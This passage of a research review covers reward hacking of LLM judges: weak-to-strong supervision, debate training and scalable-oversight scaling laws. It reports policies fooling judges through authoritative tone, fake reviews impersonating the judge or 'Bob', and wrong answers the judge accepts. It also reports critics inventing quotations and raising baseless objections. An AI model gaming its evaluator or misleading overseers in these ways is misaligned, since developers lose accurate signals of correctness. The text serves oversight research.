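The best-known experiments on this problem come from OpenAI. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained small models on correct labels, had them label new examples, and fine-tuned much larger models from the GPT-4 family on those labels. The tasks were 22 language classification datasets, chess puzzles, and predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Their measure of success was the performance gap recovered:

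(strong model trained on weak labels − weak model) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak model)

If a weak model scores 60%, and a strong model scores 90% when trained on correct labels but 75% when trained on the weak model's labels, then the weak labels recover half of the gap between 60% and 90%. When a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised GPT-4, it recovered roughly half of the gap on the language tasks. An extra loss term that encouraged confident predictions raised this to nearly 80%. The method did much worse at predicting people's preferences, which is the task closest to judging.

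A strong model can beat its weaker teacher because it may already know how to do the task, in which case the labels only have to indicate which task is wanted. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* gives two reasons why this could get harder with future models. First, future models will probably represent human mistakes well and could copy them, whereas today's large models may have no ready way to imitate a small model's mistakes. Second, today's models have already seen human-level work in their pretraining data, so that level of performance may be unusually easy to bring out. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeats the experiment with 12 pairs of open models and attributes the gain to complementary knowledge, i.e. the teacher and student know different things.

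None of this involved long optimisation against a live judge. The weak model wrote its labels before the strong model's training began, so the strong model could learn the errors in them but not find new ones. In reinforcement learning, a policy keeps producing new answers, and any that fool the judge earn a reward. Recent theory does not cover that stage either. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) studies how a strong model learns to estimate a reward from a weaker one, before anyone optimises a policy on the estimate. We can therefore infer little from the 2023 recovery figures about how a policy will behave once it can earn reward from its judge's mistakes.

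### A policy that overtakes its judge

A Google DeepMind study of August 2026 by Kenton and colleagues tested this directly, using a private set of problems similar to those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students. They trained the policy, a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, on half of the problems and kept the other half for validation. The reward came from the votes of the frozen Flash Lite judge from the first section. The policy wrote hidden reasoning and then a visible solution, and the judge read only the solution. The researchers used the answer key to measure results, not to compute the reward.

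Across three random seeds, this baseline's reward kept rising, but validation accuracy peaked early, at 72.6% on average, and then declined. The judge accepted more wrong answers as training went on, and its MCC fell steadily. Gao and colleagues had found the same rise and fall with learned reward models.

The policy learned crude tricks, such as writing in an authoritative tone, taking unjustified shortcuts, declaring problems flawed, and inserting commentary in the voice of the judge or of an opponent called Bob. The policy's prompt mentioned Bob, but the baseline didn't include him. This impersonation appeared in about 90% of cases by 30% of the way through training, and in almost all cases by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

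One of the published transcripts shows how this worked. A boss puts nine letters on a secretary's pile during the day, in numerical order, and the secretary types whichever letter is on top. Before lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. In how many different orders could the remaining letters be typed after lunch? The policy reasoned that any subset of letters 1 to 7 might still be on the pile, and answered 2⁷ = 128. It had assumed that letter 9 would always be the first one typed after lunch. In fact the secretary may have typed letter 9 already, or it may arrive after any number of the others. If *k* of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 allows *k* + 2 possibilities, so the correct count is

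Σ C(7, *k*) · (*k* + 2) = 704

After giving its answer, the policy added a mock review in which Bob found no flaws and an imagined judge called the logic clean. The real judge repeated the policy's argument almost step by step and accepted the answer of 128.

Tricks like these also carried over well to new problems. The gap between training and validation reward was much smaller with the judge than with the answer key, and cutting the training set to a fifth of its size increased this difference. Kenton and colleagues say they don't yet understand the gap, but they suggest that a judge's weaknesses may be much the same from one problem to the next, while mathematical skill is more specific to the problem. If so, a small number of exploitable prompts could teach a policy to exploit the judge everywhere.

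They then weakened the judge by switching off its reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words, and the policy exploited it sooner. This result doesn't show whether the judge's quality or its distance from the policy determines how soon the policy exploits it. Wang studied that question by varying the two separately.

Two simple remedies failed. In the first, the judge chose the better of two solutions, but the policy exploited this even faster because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. In the second, the policy had to write its solution as short numbered steps, which should have made it easier to check. Accuracy peaked lower and then fell quickly, perhaps because the policy was optimized for the format at the expense of the mathematics.

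### Adding a critic

The remedy that did help was debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018. A weak judge may miss an error in a long solution but recognise it once someone points it out. The model being trained is the strongest critic available, so debate uses it to find errors in its own solutions. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had already reported that debate training helped judges, but its debaters argued for assigned answers, half of which were wrong. Kenton and colleagues let the policy choose its own answer, so they could measure whether debate improved the answers themselves.

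Their main version works as follows:

1. The policy, acting as solver, writes a solution.
2. The same policy, with a different prompt, acts as critic. It reads the problem and the visible solution and writes a short critique.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times.
4. The solver's reward is the share of votes in its favour, *r*, and the critic's reward is 1 − *r*.

If six votes favor the solution, the critic's reward is 0.25. A better critique that changed four of those votes would raise the reward to 0.75. A wrong solution that would otherwise have persuaded the judge can therefore lose its reward when a critic exposes the error.

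For each training problem, the algorithm picks one of the two turns at random and samples several versions of it, so about half of each batch trains solutions and half trains critiques. Both kinds of training update the same weights. After training, the developer discards the critic and uses only the first solution.

With debate, the judge's MCC stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. In one debate, the solver based its answer on a minimum that the variables could not reach. The critic explained this within its 100-word limit, and the judge ruled against the solution. In another, the critic raised a false objection to a correct solution, and the judge worked through the algebra and dismissed the objection.

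The table compares the peaks in accuracy on the validation problems.

| Source of reward | Runs | Peak accuracy | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 3 | 0.7263 | 0.7174 |
| Judge with debate | 4 | 0.7474 | 0.7369 |
| Answer key | 1 | 0.7730 | 0.7585 |

Kenton and colleagues describe the gain as 45% of the performance gap recovered:

(0.7474 − 0.7263) / (0.7730 − 0.7263) = 0.0211 / 0.0467 = 0.45

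The name comes from the 2023 work, but the baseline is different. Burns and colleagues measured from the weak model's own performance, while this formula measures from what the policy achieves with the judge alone. The judge solves 66.7% of the validation problems. Measured from that score, training with the judge alone recovers 56% of the gap and debate recovers 76%. Both baselines are valid, but debate's 45% is not directly comparable with the earlier figures of a half and 80%.

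#### How firm is the 45%?

The paper gives a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but warns that this is overconfident. The calculation treats several answers to the same problem as independent, although they tend to be right or wrong together. Even under that assumption, the published intervals imply a range of roughly 17% to 74% for the share of the gap recovered. Only one run used the answer key, so the spread between such runs is unknown.

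The way the peaks were chosen could also favour debate. For each run, Kenton and colleagues picked the stretch of training with the best validation result. The highest of several noisy measurements is usually a little too high, and the error grows with the noise and with the number of similar stretches to choose from, so a long plateau makes it worse. The debate figures are noisier, since the published intervals imply about 1,600 answers in each debate run's peak stretch and about 3,200 in each baseline run's. If a debate run had ten separate stretches with the same true accuracy, and a baseline run had three close to its peak, the best stretch would overstate accuracy by about 1.6 points for debate and 0.7 points for the baseline. The gap between those errors would account for nearly half of the 2.1-point difference. The number of comparable stretches is a guess. Measuring each chosen checkpoint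 again on new problems would remove the bias.

Kenton and colleagues regard the plateau as more important than the height of the peak, with good reason. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy starts to fall, so a method that holds its accuracy when run too long is more useful than one that peaks one or two points higher and then declines.

### Is the benefit from debate or from slower training?

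Debate trained more slowly by design. To keep the two roles stable, Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate to a quarter of the baseline's, and only half of each batch trained solutions. If progress is proportional to both, the solver learned one eighth as much per step, so a full debate run would take it only as far as the baseline got in the first 12.5% of its run. The impersonation figure of 90% comes from the 30% mark, so on this estimate the debate runs may have ended too early for the same tricks to appear.

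One eighth is only a rough estimate. Many optimisers rescale their updates, so halving the share of solutions need not halve progress, and training the critic also changes the solver's weights. It is fairer to compare each run with its own time to peak. Accuracy under debate levelled off about 40% of the way through, so the full run lasted about 2.5 times as long as the climb. If the baseline had clearly declined by the time it had trained for 2.5 times as long as it took to peak, slower training alone would not explain debate's plateau. Kenton and colleagues do not report this comparison.

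The direct test would be to train with the judge alone, at the lower learning rate and with half as many solutions per batch, until accuracy had peaked and had time to fall. Neither the main experiments nor the appendices include such a run. A lower learning rate might also raise the peak by itself, so this run would help explain the 2.1 points as well as the delay.

The closest thing to a control is a preliminary experiment with a frozen critic, which did about as well as the baseline or worse. If that experiment also used a low learning rate, slower training can't be the whole explanation. But Kenton and colleagues don't report the rate, and a frozen critic would not have required the same precaution. They conclude that the critic has to train alongside the solver. But when Gould and colleagues (2026), whose work they cite, simulated training by picking the best of several samples, they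 found that adding a critic improved accuracy and that optimising it added little.

Other results suggest that debate does more than slow the problem down. Kenton and colleagues had solvers face critics from slightly earlier and later in training. For about the first 40% of the run, later solvers beat the same critic more often than earlier ones did. After that the improvement became inconsistent, which suggests that the solver had stopped finding better ways to win. In the baseline, by contrast, the reward kept rising after accuracy had peaked. However, the compared checkpoints were only 5% of the run apart, so a slow drift between them would be hard to see.

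The weakened judge provides better evidence. With this judge, Kenton and colleagues compared the baseline, ordinary debate, and a three-turn version in which the solver answers the critique. The judge's MCC was most stable with three turns and least stable in the baseline. Both debate versions have two roles, so the cut in learning rate probably applied to both. Adding the third turn reduces the share of the batch that trains first solutions from a half to a third, a much smaller change than between the baseline and debate, so the extra turn itself probably helped. Slower training is still likely to explain part of the delay in the main result, but we can't tell how much without the missing run.

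### The critic exploits the judge too

The critic's reward also depends on a judge with weaknesses. In preliminary runs without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and soon won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues then penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. They expect the critic to exploit the judge in debate training unless something restricts the players.

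The limits stopped the collapse but did not make the critic honest. One of its prompts told it to confirm correct solutions and described misleading the judge as a failure. It often conceded early in training but rarely did by the end, because its reward was higher when the judge rejected a solution. It learned to point out steps the solver had skipped and to quibble over the wording of problems. At 150 words, it used bold text and emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate. With the weakened judge, it routinely invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the solver had misread the problem.

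In a separate experiment, the solver's prompt told it to give a convincing but wrong answer. Accuracy started much lower than with the normal prompt, but training on the reward raised it to a similar peak, both with and without debate. The solver had learned to ignore the instruction, presumably because solving the problem was the easier way to win. This is a mild test, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, since a habit acquired in earlier training could be harder to remove than an instruction in the prompt.

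They accept some dishonesty from the critic because its text is discarded after training. They compare it to a lawyer who argues one side regardless of the facts. A critic that objects to every solution may even force the solver to write more carefully. But false objections use up words that could have exposed a subtle error, which is already harder to explain under a strict word limit.

Finding an error may not be enough to persuade the judge. Kenton and colleagues trained critics with the answer key while holding the solver fixed. A critic rewarded for classifying solutions as right or wrong learned to do so reasonably well. A critic rewarded for getting the judge to the correct verdict improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge's votes were noisy or seldom changed. The task makes this harder because the judge has to decide whether the final answer is right, and a solution with a flawed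 step can still end in the right answer. So even after the critic exposes a flaw, the judge may have to solve the problem itself, which a weak judge does badly.

Experiments without training suggest when a critic is useful. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested debate on code and logic problems and found that it helped only when the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals made no difference. Kenton and colleagues also saw no benefit from a rebuttal with their normal judge, but did see one with the weakened judge.

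*When does debate help a weak judge?*, a later post by the same team (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), adds that debate beats consultancy, in which a single model argues its case to the judge, only if the judge is above some threshold of ability. That seems to conflict with the finding that the weakened judge gained most from extra turns. One possible explanation is that this judge was still a capable model with less room to think, so it may have remained above the threshold, whereas a judge too weak to follow either side could not use the exchange.

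### Why another debate study found more exploitation

In a similar experiment at about the same time, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained a solver and a critic on mathematics with a weaker judge. They compared debate with training on the judge alone and with training on correct answers. The solver's accuracy rose, and with the weaker of their two judges it rose more under debate than with the judge alone. But the critic learned to make harsh and baseless objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The judge thus got worse as the solver improved, whereas Kenton and colleagues found that their judge stayed stable.

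Accuracy can rise under such a judge because training depends on differences in reward between solutions to the same problem. Suppose a judge gives two correct solutions a score of 0.8 each and two wrong ones 0.4 each, and a harsh critic then lowers those scores to 0.3 and 0.1. By majority vote the judge now rejects all four, so its verdicts no longer separate right from wrong. But the correct solutions still score above the group's average, so training still reinforces them. In the DeepMind baseline, the judge failed in the opposite direction. When a wrong solution gets the same high score as a correct one, training doesn't favour the correct one. A critic can also remove the difference by winning every vote, so that every solution gets zero. That may be why accuracy collapsed in the runs without word limits.

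Kenton and colleagues explain the contrast mainly by task difficulty. The Qwen policy in the other study was already close to mastering its dataset, an easier set of competition problems, and the experimenters limited its reasoning to 768 tokens. When a solver is right 90% of the time, a critic that objects only to real errors can win at most 10% of debates, and to win more it has to make false objections succeed. Even at its peak, the DeepMind policy got about a quarter of its problems wrong, so an honest critic had more errors to find.

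The judges also differed. The DeepMind judge reasoned through solutions at length before voting, while the weaker judge in the other study was a Llama model with 8 billion parameters. When Kenton and colleagues restricted their own judge's reasoning, the critic began bluffing and easily swayed it, much as Wells and colleagues had seen. So the judge's thoroughness is at least as plausible an explanation as the difficulty of the problems. The strict word limits probably helped too, since they prevented the long critiques that had won in the unrestricted runs. The order of turns can't explain the difference, because the critic spoke last in the main version of both experiments.

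Nobody has varied these factors one at a time. The published curves from Wells and colleagues also come from a single random seed, so chance may explain some of the contrast. A useful next experiment would be to train the DeepMind policy on problems it has nearly mastered, with the same judge and word limits. If the critic began to win with false objections, task difficulty would be the likely cause.

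Both studies used mathematics, where a careful judge can check a false objection by working through the steps. A judge of an essay or a research plan has less to check an objection against, and persuasive language may sway the judge more. Kenton and colleagues propose studying such tasks without an answer key by using a stronger model, kept out of training, as the gold measure for a smaller policy and judge.

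## What decides how fast and how far a judge is exploited?

Two accounts could explain why Kenton and colleagues saw faster exploitation with a weakened judge. On the *gap account*, the damage depends on how far the judge's ability falls short of the policy's, so a developer can keep exploitation in check by upgrading the judge whenever the policy improves. On the *judge account*, the damage depends on how well the judge tells right answers from wrong ones, whatever the policy's ability. Upgrading the judge just to keep pace with the policy then isn't enough, because even a weak policy will exploit a mediocre judge.

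### Oversight as a contest of ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, gave the gap account a mathematical form. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. Each has an Elo rating, as in chess, and the Guard's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

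Equal ratings give 50%, and a Guard rated 400 points lower wins 9% of the time.

These ratings measure skill at one particular game. In the model, skill stays flat until a player has enough general ability to play at all, then rises in a straight line, and then flattens again once more ability no longer helps. If each player is on the rising part, with general ability g, slope m and intercept a, the difference in ratings is

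E_H − E_G = (a_H − a_G) + m_H·g_H − m_G·g_G

If the slopes are equal, the outcome depends only on the gap in general ability. But if m_H is zero, only the Guard's general ability matters, which is the judge account. The measured slopes varied between games. In debate, the judge's skill rose with general ability while the debaters' skill stayed flat. When Houdinis hid backdoors in code, their skill rose faster than the Guards'. So under this model, either account can be right, depending on the task.

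Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed in a chain where each trusted model supervises a somewhat stronger one. For a total gap of 400 points, they put the chance of success at 51.7% in debate and at 9.4% to 13.5% in the other three games. The models played these games from prompts, without training against the Guard, so we can't infer from the ratings which weaknesses in a judge a model would learn to exploit over hundreds of steps of reinforcement learning.

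### Twelve pairings of policy and judge

Wang tested the two accounts by training models in October 2026. The policies were Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on 2,000 worked solutions, they solved 33% and 61% of 200 held-out problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic word problems. Eight frozen judges, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, supplied the rewards in 12 pairings of policy and judge. Each pairing had two to four runs of 150 to 250 GRPO steps, with no KL penalty. According to the paper, Claude Opus 5.5 ran all the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction. A written plan for each stage was locked before its runs, and the paper lists departures from those plans.

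Judges make mistakes before any training, so a raw false positive rate (FPR) would mix old errors with new ones. Wang therefore set a threshold for each pairing at which the judge initially accepted 80% of right answers, and defined the *fooled fraction* as

h = (FPR − FPR at start) / (1 − FPR at start)

At h = 0 the judge accepts no more wrong answers than it did originally, and at h = 1 it accepts every wrong answer. For the 0.5B policy under the 3B Qwen judge, the FPR rose from 0.265 to 0.86, so h = (0.86 − 0.265)/(1 − 0.265), or about 0.81. In the table, speed is the step at which h first stays at 0.3 or more for two consecutive five-step windows, and depth is h over steps 101 to 150.

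| Judge | Policy | Starting AUROC | FPR, start → steps 101–150 | Steps to h ≥ 0.3 | Depth (h) | Accuracy at step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 0.16 → 0.47 | 49 | 0.37 | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 0.22 → 0.54 | 45 | 0.41 | 61% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 0.36 → 0.78 | 23 | 0.65 | 59% |
| Llama 8B | 0.5B | 0.842 | 0.28 → 0.76 | 23 | 0.67 | 30% |
| Llama 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 0.54 → 0.91 | 34 | 0.80 | 44% |
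| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 0.27 → 0.86 | 17 | 0.82 | 25% |
| Llama 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 0.45 → 0.91 | 19 | 0.83 | 11% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 0.5B | 0.829 | 0.27 → 0.89 | 17 | 0.85 | 21% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 0.56 → 0.98 | 17 | 0.97 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 0.45 → 0.99 | 14 | 0.98 | 9% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1.5B | 0.702 | 0.55 → 0.99 | 18 | 0.98 | 47% |
| OLMo-2 1B | 0.5B | 0.759 | 0.43 → 0.99 | 13 | 0.99 | 2% |

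No pairing's average accuracy rose by more than 4 points at any evaluation, and accuracy collapsed under the weakest judges. The policies didn't use the crude tricks that appeared in the DeepMind runs. Wang and an AI agent read 220 accepted answers and found that the first error was a wrong plan for solving the problem in 127, an arithmetic slip in 54 and a misread quantity in 28. The policies also didn't pad their answers. In 11 of the 12 pairings, the wrong answers the judge accepted were shorter than the ones it rejected.

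### Depth follows the judge, but speed is less clear

Policies tended to fool a judge less deeply when its starting AUROC was higher (rank correlation −0.69, 95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between depth and the gap was only −0.30, and its interval included zero. Within each model family, the policies also fooled the larger judge less deeply.

Size is a poor guide when the judges come from different model families, though. The 0.5B policy reached a depth of 0.37 against the 7B Qwen judge, 0.67 against the 8B Llama judge and 0.85 against the 7B OLMo judge. Ranking these three judges by AUROC gives the right order, but AUROC leaves much of the difference in depth unexplained. The 3B Qwen and 8B Llama judges started with almost the same AUROC on this policy's answers, about 0.84, but the policy reached a depth of 0.82 against the Qwen judge and 0.67 against the Llama judge.

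The data can't formally separate the two accounts. Wang measures the gap as the log-odds of the judge's AUROC minus the log-odds of the policy's accuracy. For any one policy the second term is constant, so the gap and AUROC rank the judges identically, and only comparing the two policies can distinguish them. The interval for the difference between the two correlations with depth reaches zero, and it is too narrow because the pairings share judges and policies and aren't independent.

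Wang planned two comparisons of speed in advance. In the first, the 3B Qwen judge had a bigger lead over the 0.5B policy than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B policy (2.40 against 1.49 on the log-odds scale), so the gap account predicts that the 3B judge would resist exploitation for at least as long. Instead, the 3B judge's policy fooled it 3.5 times sooner at the planned threshold of h = 0.5, and 2.6 times sooner at h = 0.3. The lower threshold is fairer, because h for the 7B judge levelled off below 0.5 and several of its runs never reached 0.5. The second comparison, between the 1.5B judge with the 0.5B policy and the 3B judge with the 1.5B policy, also went against the gap account, by a factor of 1.6 at h = 0.3.

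Both comparisons change the policy and the judge together. Holding the judge fixed is more informative, and the table allows this for four judges. The larger policy is closer to each judge in ability, and each judge has a lower AUROC on its answers, so under both accounts it should fool each judge sooner than the smaller policy does. It took longer with three of the four (17 steps against 14, 23 against 17, and 34 against 19) and about as long with the 7B judge. The samples are small, but they suggest that something else affects speed.

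#### Judges weaker than the policy

The main weakness of the study is that only one judge was smaller than its policy. That judge, Qwen3 0.6B, solved 58.5% of the held-out problems and the policy solved 61%, so the policy was only slightly better. The judge lasted about as long as the 1.5B Qwen2.5 judge did against the same policy, and both ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer. In Kenton and colleagues' study, the policy clearly overtook its judge, and these 12 pairings don't contradict their claim that exploitation is worst in that situation. Their judge also reasoned before voting, while the judges in these pairings did not.

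The best evidence on scorers far smaller than the policy is still from 2022. Gao and colleagues compared policies 100 and 500 times the size of a 12-million-parameter reward model. Actual reward fell short of predicted reward by almost the same amount for both policies, and a 3-billion-parameter reward model gave a similar result. They also found that larger reward models helped. Together, these findings favour the judge account, although a much more capable policy might still find new exploits.

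### When sampled accuracy rises without learning

In 11 of Wang's 12 pairings, the answers that policies wrote during training became more accurate at first. For the 1.5B policy under the 3B judge, accuracy rose from 51% to 74%, but most of this rise had a cause other than the policy learning arithmetic from the judge's scores.

During training, the policy picks each token at random according to its probabilities, whereas greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Suppose the policy's greedy answer to a problem is correct and has a probability of 40%, with the other 60% spread over many wrong answers. If training raises the correct answer's probability to 80%, sampled accuracy doubles, but greedy accuracy stays the same because greedy decoding already gave the right answer. Wang calls this *sharpening*.

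To check for it, Wang had each policy write four sampled answers and one greedy answer to every held-out problem, before training and after 50 steps. Under the 3B judge, the 0.5B policy gained 13 points in sampled accuracy and 0.4 in greedy accuracy. The 1.5B policy gained 23 points in sampled accuracy and 3.5 in greedy accuracy. Neither greedy gain was statistically distinguishable from zero. Two other pairings showed the same pattern. A validity check failed because the starting policies' greedy accuracy was 2 to 3 points below the value logged earlier, and Wang couldn't find the reason. Wang measured accuracy the same way before and after training, so this probably doesn't affect the conclusion.

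Sharpening is useful if people will sample randomly from the model, because they will get more right answers. It isn't a sign of exploitation, since policies trained on checked answers sharpened too. But it mostly brings out ability the policy already had, and the gains stop once the policy gives the same answer to a question nearly every time.

Those checked-answer runs, which gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, were the study's control. In them, the 1.5B policy's greedy accuracy rose by 5.4 points on 500 problems (interval 1.3 to 9.6), so this policy could have learned from the same amount of training under the judges. The 0.5B policy gained 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), which could be chance, and its accuracy may have stayed flat under the judges only because training was too short. For the larger policy, the contrast with the control is clearest under weak judges, where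 accuracy fell by up to 18 points. Under the 7B judge, its accuracy ended where it started, but the standard error on 200 problems is more than 3 points, so a gain nearly as large as the control's could have gone undetected.

### A judge that could have known better

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) removed the difference in size by having the same model write and judge the answers. In the main experiments, Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each GSM8K problem and judged them without a reference answer. DPO then trained it to prefer an accepted answer to a rejected one. The answer format left little room for reasoning, which kept accuracy low. After two rounds, acceptance had risen from 72% to 94%, but accuracy was still about 20%. When Zhou chose the pairs by checking the answers instead, accuracy rose by 3 points and the judge's overstatement didn't grow.

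An identity shows how large the overstatement can get. With FNR for the share of right answers that the judge rejects,

acceptance − accuracy = (1 − accuracy)·FPR − accuracy·FNR

The false positive rate can't exceed 1, so the difference can't exceed 1 − accuracy. At 20% accuracy the ceiling is 80 points, and the observed difference was 74. When the model could reason before answering, it got 84% of problems right, and the difference reached only 9 points. The ceiling follows from arithmetic alone, but it implies that a policy has the most room to mislead on tasks where it usually fails.

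Given room to reason, the 4B judge model solves 93% of these problems by itself. Yet it accepted most of the policy's wrong answers, and it still accepted 72% of them when told to recompute each solution. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing, it accepted 1.2%, on a sample of 128 problems. The judge was the same model each time, so neither its size nor its ability to solve the problems determined how easily the policy could fool it. Zhou then had the judge solve each problem without seeing the policy's answer and accept only a match. With that verdict as the reward, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers across three runs, but the policy's accuracy still didn't improve.

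Having the judge commit to its own answer first helps only if the judge can do the task. A judge that solves 93% of the problems is close to an answer key for a policy that solves 20%. On harder programming tasks, Zhou used a judge's verdicts to select the best of 16 solutions. Committing to an answer first reduced an 8B judge's overstatement from 38 to 23 points but increased a 1.7B judge's from 59 to 64, because most of the smaller judge's own solutions were wrong. The same could easily happen to a judge once the policy is better at the task than it is. The method also needs answers that can be matched exactly, which rules out essays and most research.

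Adding more judges gave limited protection. Requiring three models from different families to accept an answer unanimously still let through 55% of the self-trained policy's wrong answers in one run, and 65% on average over three runs. Applying Wang's fooled fraction to Zhou's figures gives 0.17 for a Llama judge and 0.65 for a Gemma judge, neither of which was used in training. Wang also gave a 3B Llama model the wrong answers that had fooled Qwen judges, and got values from −0.18 to 0.36. Wang re-scored only the successful exploits, so the measurements aren't identical, but both suggest that an independent judge's protection varies a great deal.

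### How often the policy makes the right mistake

Neither account considers how often the policy produces the errors that a judge accepts. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, made that frequency half of their prediction. Their judges compare the policy's answer with a reference answer, and some of them accept absurd ones, such as a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:". For each such pattern they compute its *exposure*, the expected number of rewarded answers per training step:

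exposure = answers per step × share showing the pattern × share of those the judge accepts

With 256 answers per step, a pattern that appears in 2% of answers and is accepted by the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of 3.1. A pattern that appears in 0.5% of answers has an exposure of only 1.2, even if the judge accepts it 90% of the time.

These patterns appeared in only 19 of 174,760 answers from an ordinary policy, so Lyu and colleagues added them to the fine-tuning data at different rates. The policy learned to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. Ranking the patterns by the judge's false positive rate alone predicted the first one exploited in 6 runs, and ranking them by how often the policy used them predicted it in 2. No policy learned to exploit a pattern with an exposure below 1.92.

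Higher overall accuracy did not protect the judge. On hard problems, policies exploited a judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs, but exploited the model it was developed from, which had 93.3% accuracy, in one. Ordinary answers almost never consist of a single brace, so accuracy on them doesn't measure a judge's weakness to such answers. In Wang's runs, the policies exploited ordinary wrong answers, so AUROC on ordinary answers measured that weakness directly. The judge account therefore fits these results best if "accuracy" means accuracy on the errors that the policy is likely to make.

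Exposure may also explain why the larger policy was often slower in Wang's experiments. Early in training, the 0.5B policy got about 76% of its sampled answers wrong, and the 3B judge accepted about 27% of wrong answers, so roughly 20% of all samples were rewarded errors. For the 1.5B policy under the 7B judge, the corresponding rates were 50% and 22%, so 11% of samples were rewarded errors. Across the 12 pairings, the share of rewarded errors has a rank correlation of −0.62 with the number of steps to h = 0.3, compared with 0.51 for AUROC and 0.15 for the gap. The −0.62 was calculated after the fact from the published tables, and the 12 pairings overlap, so the link is only a hypothesis for a new experiment to test. But the share of rewarded errors gives the right order in both planned comparisons, and for each of the three judges that the larger policy took longer to fool.

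Problem difficulty matters for a related reason. Lyu and colleagues ran 12 matched pairs that differed only in whether the problems were hard or easy for the policy. The policy exploited the judge on the hard problems in seven pairs, and never on the easy ones. On a hard problem, an accepted exploit is often the only answer in its group to earn a reward, so its advantage was about 2.6 times as large as on an easy problem. A more capable policy may therefore be less likely to exploit a judge on a fixed set of problems, but developers tend to move on to harder problems as their models improve, which would remove that benefit.

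### Does levelling off count as self-limiting?

A developer can make a judge accept fewer wrong answers by raising the score an answer needs. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026) measured the effects of this on factual questions. At the default threshold, the trained models learned 7 to 19 wrong answers per 100 training questions because the judge had rewarded those answers. A much stricter threshold reduced this to about one, but for every 100 new questions, the models then withheld 20 to 44 correct answers they could have given. Two judges with the same AUROC can therefore cause quite different damage if their thresholds differ.

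At a fixed threshold, h rises quickly in most of Wang's runs and then levels off. For most of the judges, it levels off because there is little left to exploit. Outside the two pairings with the 7B Qwen judge, the judges ended up accepting 76% to 99% of wrong answers. A fooled fraction can't rise above 1, so a curve that flattens at 0.98 is evidence that the judge has failed almost completely.

The harm can also keep growing after h has flattened. Zhou's ceiling of 1 − accuracy rises when accuracy falls. Under the 1B OLMo judge, accuracy fell from 33% to 2%, which raised the ceiling from 67 points to 98. Depth is an average over steps 101 to 150, so it may not be a final level. Under the 3B Llama judge, h was still rising between steps 151 and 200.

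The 7B Qwen judge is the best candidate for a case where exploitation limits itself. Accuracy held steady with both policies, and h stayed around 0.4 without a KL penalty. Correcting for answers that the automatic checker misread lowers the larger policy's h from 0.41 to 0.37. Even so, late in training the judge accepted about half of all wrong answers, two to three times its original rate. Nobody has shown why exploitation slowed. It is also unknown whether it would have resumed, since the longest of these runs lasted 250 steps.

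## When does training settle on the intended behaviour and not on the loophole?

Exploitation of Wang's 7B Qwen judge may have slowed because fooling it further had become harder than the alternatives. Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, argues more generally in *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* that training tends to find the easiest way to score well. If the policy can score well only by breaking a safeguard, the safeguard has to withstand everything that training can do to it. But if the policy can also score well by behaving as intended, the safeguard only has to be harder to break than the intended behaviour is to learn. Nanda calls this a much lower bar, though he says he doesn't know whether his intuitions on the subject are right.

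### Closing off one route

Nanda's example is concept ablation fine-tuning (CAFT), which he helped to develop. It addresses emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on narrow bad examples, such as code with security holes, starts giving harmful answers on unrelated subjects too. A model can fit such data by learning to write insecure code or by becoming malicious in general. CAFT tries to close off the second route. The researcher finds a direction **v** in the activations that represents the unwanted concept, and during training replaces each activation vector **h** with

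**h**′ = **h** − (**v**·**h**)**v**

where **v** has length 1. The part of **h** along **v** is now zero, so the model can't use it to fit the data. In practice the method removes several directions at once, from the gradients as well as the activations. Unlike a probe penalty, CAFT doesn't reward the policy for a low score on a detector. But the model could still fit the data by representing the concept in some other direction.

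Nanda says only that the method "seems to somewhat work", and later tests support this. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt. Throughout training, they removed a direction linked to a misaligned persona. When they trained only a small set of added weights, this reduced broad misalignment from 4.75% to 1.6%, while removing a random direction left it at 4.4%. The model kept its narrow coding skill. When they trained all the weights of a 32-billion-parameter model, removing the persona direction reduced misalignment from 21.4% to 9.8%.

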